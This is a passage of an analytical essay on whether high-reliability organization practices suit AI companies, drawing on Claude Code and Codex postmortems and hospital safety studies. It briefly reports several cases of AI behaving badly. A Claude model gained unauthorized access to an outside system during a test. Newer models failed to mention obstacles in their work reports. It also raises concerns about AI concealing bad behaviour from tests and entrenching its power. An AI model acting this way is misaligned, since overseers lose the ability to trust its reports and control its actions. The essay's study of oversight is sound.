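Anthropic's remedies include having more employees use the exact public build of Claude Code instead of the version used to test new features. This puts staff closer to the front line, where they can notice faults in the program customers use. InfoQ (2026) goes too far in blaming the different builds for Anthropic's failure to catch all three problems. Anthropic knew about the tradeoff in the first change, and it missed the reasoning bug even when it tested external builds. Employees may also work differently from customers, for example by leaving fewer sessions idle. The postmortem therefore also includes other measures, such as gradual rollouts and a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt.

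Anthropic also tried using AI to find the bug. Given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the mistake in the original change, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The result is promising, but Anthropic already knew that this code contained a bug, and it does not say how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on sound code.

The postmortem credits users who submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. Some did a lot of work. LeadDev describes a widely shared analysis, attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, which argued that Claude had moved away from a "research-first" approach of reading files before acting. Anthropic had begun investigating reports in early March but found them hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. It published its postmortem about seven weeks after the first change. In the meantime,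 Fortune (2026) reports, some customers canceled their subscriptions and some said they felt "gaslit". This is especially damaging to reporting because customers who feel ignored can leave and stop sending reports, unlike sailors, who are still on the ship the next day.

### A search that began without evidence

OpenAI handled complaints about Codex, its coding agent, differently in the autumn of 2025. Writing for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that public complaints had grown since a new model launched on September 15. Neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main product metrics showed a problem. The team still assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time. Weick and Sutcliffe recommend this kind of strong response to a weak signal.

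The team moved all of OpenAI's employees to the same setup as outside users. It removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off for some users, to leave fewer variations to investigate. A new feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it, and they were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. A separate squad spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one. The squad resembled Dietterich's small group that looks for "other forces".

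The squad found several small problems but no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the squad removed it. Codex also became less accurate when it summarized a long conversation repeatedly, and a bug affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. Faults this small would barely move a company-wide average. OpenAI then made the work permanent by assigning a team to monitor how Codex performs in real use.

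Even OpenAI's search seems to have missed a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, traces it to a security measure that ran each time Codex started. The fault first reached users on October 1, 2025, and was still there when OpenAI published its findings on October 31. The developer reported the cause, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it, on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the release. This is one person's account of their own discovery, but it fits the pattern, because OpenAI had evaluated every version from 0.40 onward, including 0.43, the first affected version, and had seen no decline.

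### The incidents nobody writes up

Outsiders can examine these cases only because the companies published them. In August, Israel Hayom (2026) reported similar complaints about Google's Gemini. Some users suspected Google of making the model worse so that its successor would look better, and others suspected cost-cutting. Google does not appear to have published a postmortem, so outsiders can't tell whether there was a fault or, if so, which step failed. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from their disclosures that OpenAI and Anthropic are less attentive than Google.

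The published cases are also a skewed sample of what happens inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies tend to write postmortems about problems that customers have already complained about, which favors faults that internal checks missed and users could see. They rarely publish accounts of problems that staff caught before release or that nobody noticed. Some faults produce no complaints because no customer sees them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case from January 2026 in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a security test. The company found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. Roberts admitted that HRO researchers mostly study organizations they already consider reliable. Postmortems have the opposite bias because they mostly describe failures, so they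 can show where the loop breaks but not how often it works.

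## Whether the principle can work in an AI company

Hospitals are a better test of HRO principles than aircraft carriers, because they adopted the principles deliberately and count the patients they harm. *High-Reliability Health Care* (Chassin and Loeb, 2013) states that no hospital had achieved consistent excellence throughout. It proposes that hospitals learn from industries such as commercial aviation and nuclear power, which many have since tried to do.

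### The record in hospitals

*High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies, selected from 3,305 records found by searching three databases for studies published from 2016 to 2025. It concludes that HRO practices make patients safer, although the results it reports are mixed. It does not assess the quality of the studies, because it is a scoping review, which only maps what research exists.

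The most encouraging result comes from a network of US children's hospitals, where serious safety events (errors in care that badly hurt a patient) fell from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days over three years. Morales and colleagues list 32 hospitals for this study, but only 21 took part in the high-reliability work aimed at those events. The network was also introducing care bundles, fixed sets of practices that prevent particular harms such as catheter infections, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall came from HRO principles. Across 99 hospitals in the network, only three of eight kinds of harm improved once researchers allowed for existing trends.

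Serious events were also becoming rarer elsewhere. In *Factors Related to Serious Safety Events in a Children's Hospital*, Burrus, Hall and colleagues (2021) found that their rate fell from 0.71 to 0.41 between 2015 and 2018 at 44 children's hospitals that pooled their safety data. Some of those hospitals may also have been running HRO programs, which would make a clean comparison even harder.

Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, scored 25 children's hospitals on how far they had adopted high-reliability practices. The overall score had no significant link to serious harm, but the estimate was imprecise. Each extra point could have gone with anything from 22% lower to 5% higher odds of being in a worse group for harm. One component, safety culture, had a significant link, with 37% lower odds per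 point. But Randall and colleagues ran four such tests, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

The largest comparison comes from the Veterans Health Administration. *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 facilities that began an HRO program in 2019 with 121 that began it later, 54 in 2020 and 67 in 2021. Staff at the 18 reported more events, but the two groups did not differ in serious events. Because the study compares an early start with a late one, it could hide a benefit of the program.

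### Why more reports can be good news

A reporting system contains only what staff notice and choose to write down:

reports = events × share of events reported

Reports of near misses can rise while near misses fall, if staff report a larger share of them. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 near misses a year and staff report 20% of them, or 200. After training, there are 800 near misses and staff report 40%, or 320, which is 60% more reports from a fifth fewer near misses. Children's Hospitals Today (2018) quotes one hospital's explanation of a rise in reports: "everyone's eyes and ears were open."

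That explanation can also be used to dismiss evidence against a program. Adverse events, which harm patients but not permanently, rose slightly at the 18 early veterans' facilities and fell at the others. Morales and colleagues think better reporting and detection probably caused the rise. They may be right, but if a fall in recorded harm is taken as success and a rise as a sign of awareness, no change in recorded harm could count against the program. An evaluator needs some measure that does not depend on staff filing reports.

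*A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022) describes a three-year program at the Truman veterans' hospital. During the program, reports of low-harm events rose, and death and complication rates improved relative to other veterans' hospitals. Better awareness should produce these results, but this is a single hospital, and the improvement began immediately, which is fast for a change in culture. The rate of serious events did not change. In their discussion, Morales and colleagues wrongly count Truman among the places where it fell. Their table shows that the drop was in potentially serious events, from 103.9 to 41.9 per 10,000 patients.

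Serious events are harder to overlook than near misses, but they are too rare to show quickly whether a program works. In Burrus and colleagues' data, the median hospital had about three a year. At that rate, 18 hospitals would have 54 a year. A program that cut the number by 30%, to about 38, would prevent 16, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 19 between two such years. Finding no difference in serious events is therefore weak evidence that a program failed.

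### The principle on its own

None of the 11 studies tests sensitivity to operations separately from the other principles, and surveys may not be able to. *Spanish validation of the mindful organizing scale* (Renecle, Tomás and colleagues, 2020) found that answers to a standard questionnaire on HRO habits reflect one underlying quality instead of several.

Some indirect evidence comes from Burrus and colleagues' data on 830 serious events. Reviewers tagged the causes of these events, and the most common was a lack of situational awareness, with 17.9% of the tags. That figure may be too high, because reviewers who know how a case ended can easily see what staff should have noticed.

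Hospital safety huddles also closely match the principle. Staff in different roles meet briefly to discuss which patients may be getting worse and what to do about it. *Optimising paediatric afferent component early warning systems*, a review of how hospitals detect deterioration in children, describes a study that combined huddles with a "watchstander", a charge nurse or senior resident whose main job is to know the patients at highest risk. There were nearly 50% fewer transfers to intensive care in which staff had failed to recognize the danger. A watchstander is close to Dietterich's small group with deep awareness, except that watchstanders also go looking for information on the ward.

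*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Reducing Serious Safety Events* (Ehret, Hemway and colleagues, 2025) reports that the serious event rate at a New York children's hospital fell from 1.6 to zero after four units began holding huddles. But staff documented only about seven huddles a month, and the rate might have fallen anyway because the earlier period included a surge of sick children and high staff turnover. Many huddle studies cannot rule out such explanations. *Feasibility and implementation of a daily safety brief at a children's hospital-in-a-hospital* cites a review of 24 huddle studies whose results were generally positive but came mostly from before-and-after comparisons without a control group. Still, huddles take few resources, and an AI company could adopt them more easily than it could adopt another organization's culture.

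### Feedback that arrives too late

In *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), a set of rough notes on the online forum LessWrong, Raemon argues that aircraft carriers, power plants and hospitals attempt roughly the same thing again and again, and that their errors usually lead to accidents quickly, while AI research has neither feature. Raemon also doubts that a research company should concentrate on operations, because having to respond to events moment by moment probably means something has already gone wrong. Raemon suggests that designing new aircraft might be a closer comparison than running a carrier's flight deck, but does not pursue the idea.

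AI companies now run services as well as research projects, which partly answers the objection. User feedback helped expose GPT-4o's flattery within days. But users can report only the faults they see, so the principle suits an AI company's services much better than its research.

Culture also changes slowly. Raemon describes a hospital program that reported that serious events fell to zero over nine years. Raemon was skeptical of the zero, but later treated nine years as a rough lower bound on how long such a change might take. In the year after November 2025, OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2. A company that waited for its culture to mature would go through many generations of models first, so it needs specific routines that work sooner.

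### Knowing what normal looks like

A sailor can spot a loose tool because sailors know what a clear deck looks like. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), a post by a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that there will be no such standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. An engineer designing a sensor knows what it should measure, how often and with how much error. But if an AGI founded and ran a company the way Jeff Bezos built Amazon, nobody could write down what it should be doing on a given afternoon, and its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of.

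The post is about engineering a device, whereas HRO research is about how people pay attention. The argument still matters here, because people cannot notice a deviation without some idea of what is normal. Readers raised several objections in the comments:

- AI companies already write long specifications of how their models should behave, and these grow as the models improve.
- Engineers could make AI very reliable at narrow tasks, even if they cannot specify everything.
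- A company does not need to specify every correct action. Following Nancy Leveson's approach, it can specify the outcomes it wants to prevent and the conditions that make them possible.

The author replies that an AI that is reliable in familiar conditions may fail in new ones, just as a car tested on a warm, dry indoor track may fail in cold rain. The author also argues against relying on a list of things an AI must not do, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI will obey even a rule such as "don't break the law".

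The comment about unwanted outcomes is the most useful for operational awareness. An engineer who does not know the best way to do an assignment can still notice that an agent has opened files outside it. Watching for unwanted outcomes works poorly for declines in quality. When a bug made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning, Claude Code broke no rule that a monitor could have checked. It did worse work, which is hard to recognize when every task is different.

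*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, raises a different problem. Its author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver soon notices a flat tire but may not notice a flat spare until they need it. The author worries that training AI to pass tests for bad behavior can teach it to conceal that behavior, which would turn evident failures into hidden ones.

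A driver can watch the road closely and still not notice that the spare tire is flat. Sensitivity to operations must therefore include inspecting safeguards that are not in use, and an AI company would have to test its shutdown procedures and alarms before it needs them. The engineer also notes that industrial risk assessors usually have years or decades of historical data, while AI companies have benchmarks. A popular AI service collects a large amount of data in weeks, but much of it describes a model that the company will soon replace.

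### Weak signals and competition

AI companies have to weigh even clear warnings against launch dates. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that AI is too novel for established safety science. They point out that HROs can operate safely with unreliable components if people actively manage the weaknesses, which is encouraging for companies whose models will always make some mistakes. But they add that weak signals often come from maintenance work, which companies focused on new features tend to neglect. They also describe workplaces that discourage bad news, and mention that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News".

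Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, explain how people can see a warning and still come to discount it. Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how an organization comes to accept a departure from its own safety standards because nothing terrible has happened yet. Engineers had seen hot gas erode rubber seals on space shuttle flights before Challenger broke apart in 1986. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until those who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are gradually doing the same by treating each release without a disaster as evidence that the next will be safe.

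The paper concedes that people in AI often cannot tell a worrying anomaly from normal behavior. It also concedes that the departures of safety researchers and the revisions to safety policies fit its theory, but would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two explanations, it proposes checking whether companies change their policies after new safety findings or after moves by competitors. Until somebody does this, the paper is better read as a warning than as proof that AI companies have the problem it describes.

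Competition can distort the decision even when nobody has become complacent. If a delay costs C and would prevent a failure that has probability p and costs H, the delay is worthwhile when p × H > C. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delay costs a company $10 million, and a failure would cost the company $50 million and everyone else $450 million. A company that counts only its own losses will delay if it thinks a failure is more than 20% likely. If it counted everyone's losses, the threshold would be 2%. The company will therefore ignore a weak signal that suggests a 5% chance of failure, because its own expected loss is only $2.5 million, even though the total expected loss is $25 million.

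Kroll and colleagues warn that managers cannot install a safety culture as they would an operating system. They think permission to speak up achieves little unless the organization has agreed beforehand that certain concerns will stop the work. Barkett and colleagues want companies to expand a release only on positive evidence of safety, and to give people outside the chain responsible for shipping the power to halt it. OpenAI's promise to block launches over qualitative concerns is a step in this direction, although the company itself still decides whether a concern warrants blocking a launch.

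A commenter on the AGI post who had worked on large cloud systems doubts that companies will pay for much more than this. Beyond about 99.9% reliability, the commenter writes, each improvement costs far more than the last, partly because engineers must give up features and make changes more slowly. That is a serious objection to making AI systems nearly perfect, but sensitivity to operations mostly requires small, early corrections. Competition undermines the principle more before a launch, when caution means waiting, than afterwards, when the company can return to an older version.

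The principle depends on errors staying small long enough for somebody to correct them. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* points out that an AI system that gained a chance to entrench its own power irreversibly would have to behave well the first time. Close attention to operations cannot replace strong advance evidence that the system will do so, because there may be no second attempt.

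### When AI agents do the work

If the front line is wherever the work is done, AI agents now make up much of Anthropic's front line. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, citing the company's securities filing. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

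These engineers are still responsible for the code, but they are further from the work. A programmer who writes a function learns which parts were awkward and which assumption looked doubtful, while a reviewer sees mainly the finished result. According to Kroll and colleagues, people generally make poor backups to automation, because they become complacent and lose situational awareness when they are not in active control. They cite the Uber test car that killed a cyclist in 2018, whose safety driver was supposed to take over if the automated system failed. Reviewing code is less urgent than driving, so an engineer has time to investigate, but also has far more to review. According to the filing, daily code contributions per engineer were over 45 times their 2024 level.

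People therefore depend on what the agents tell them. In "Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Whatever the cause, the effect is the same as when employees withhold signs of trouble from their managers. A missing file may be trivial or the first sign that somebody has deleted something important, and a supervisor who never hears about it cannot find out which.

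The omissions are easier to remedy in AI agents than in people, because a software company can change the instructions for all its agents in an afternoon, while a navy has to train every new sailor to speak up. OpenAI says that added instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. However, copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, so a dozen of them provide less protection than the dozen people who may listen in on a carrier's engine settings.

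Automated monitors can help people keep watch, but the tools behind some of them are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, according to Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026).

AI companies do have one advantage over hospitals, which is that they can measure what share of problems get reported. A hospital usually can't, because it doesn't know how many near misses its staff failed to report. An AI company can plant obstacles in test assignments, for example by removing a file, and count how often the agent mentions them. If an agent reported all 300 planted obstacles, the company could be about 95% confident that the agent would omit fewer than 1% of obstacles of that kind, provided it behaved the same way in real work. Engineers could also do a sample of the assignments without an agent, to keep a firsthand sense of what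 the work normally involves.
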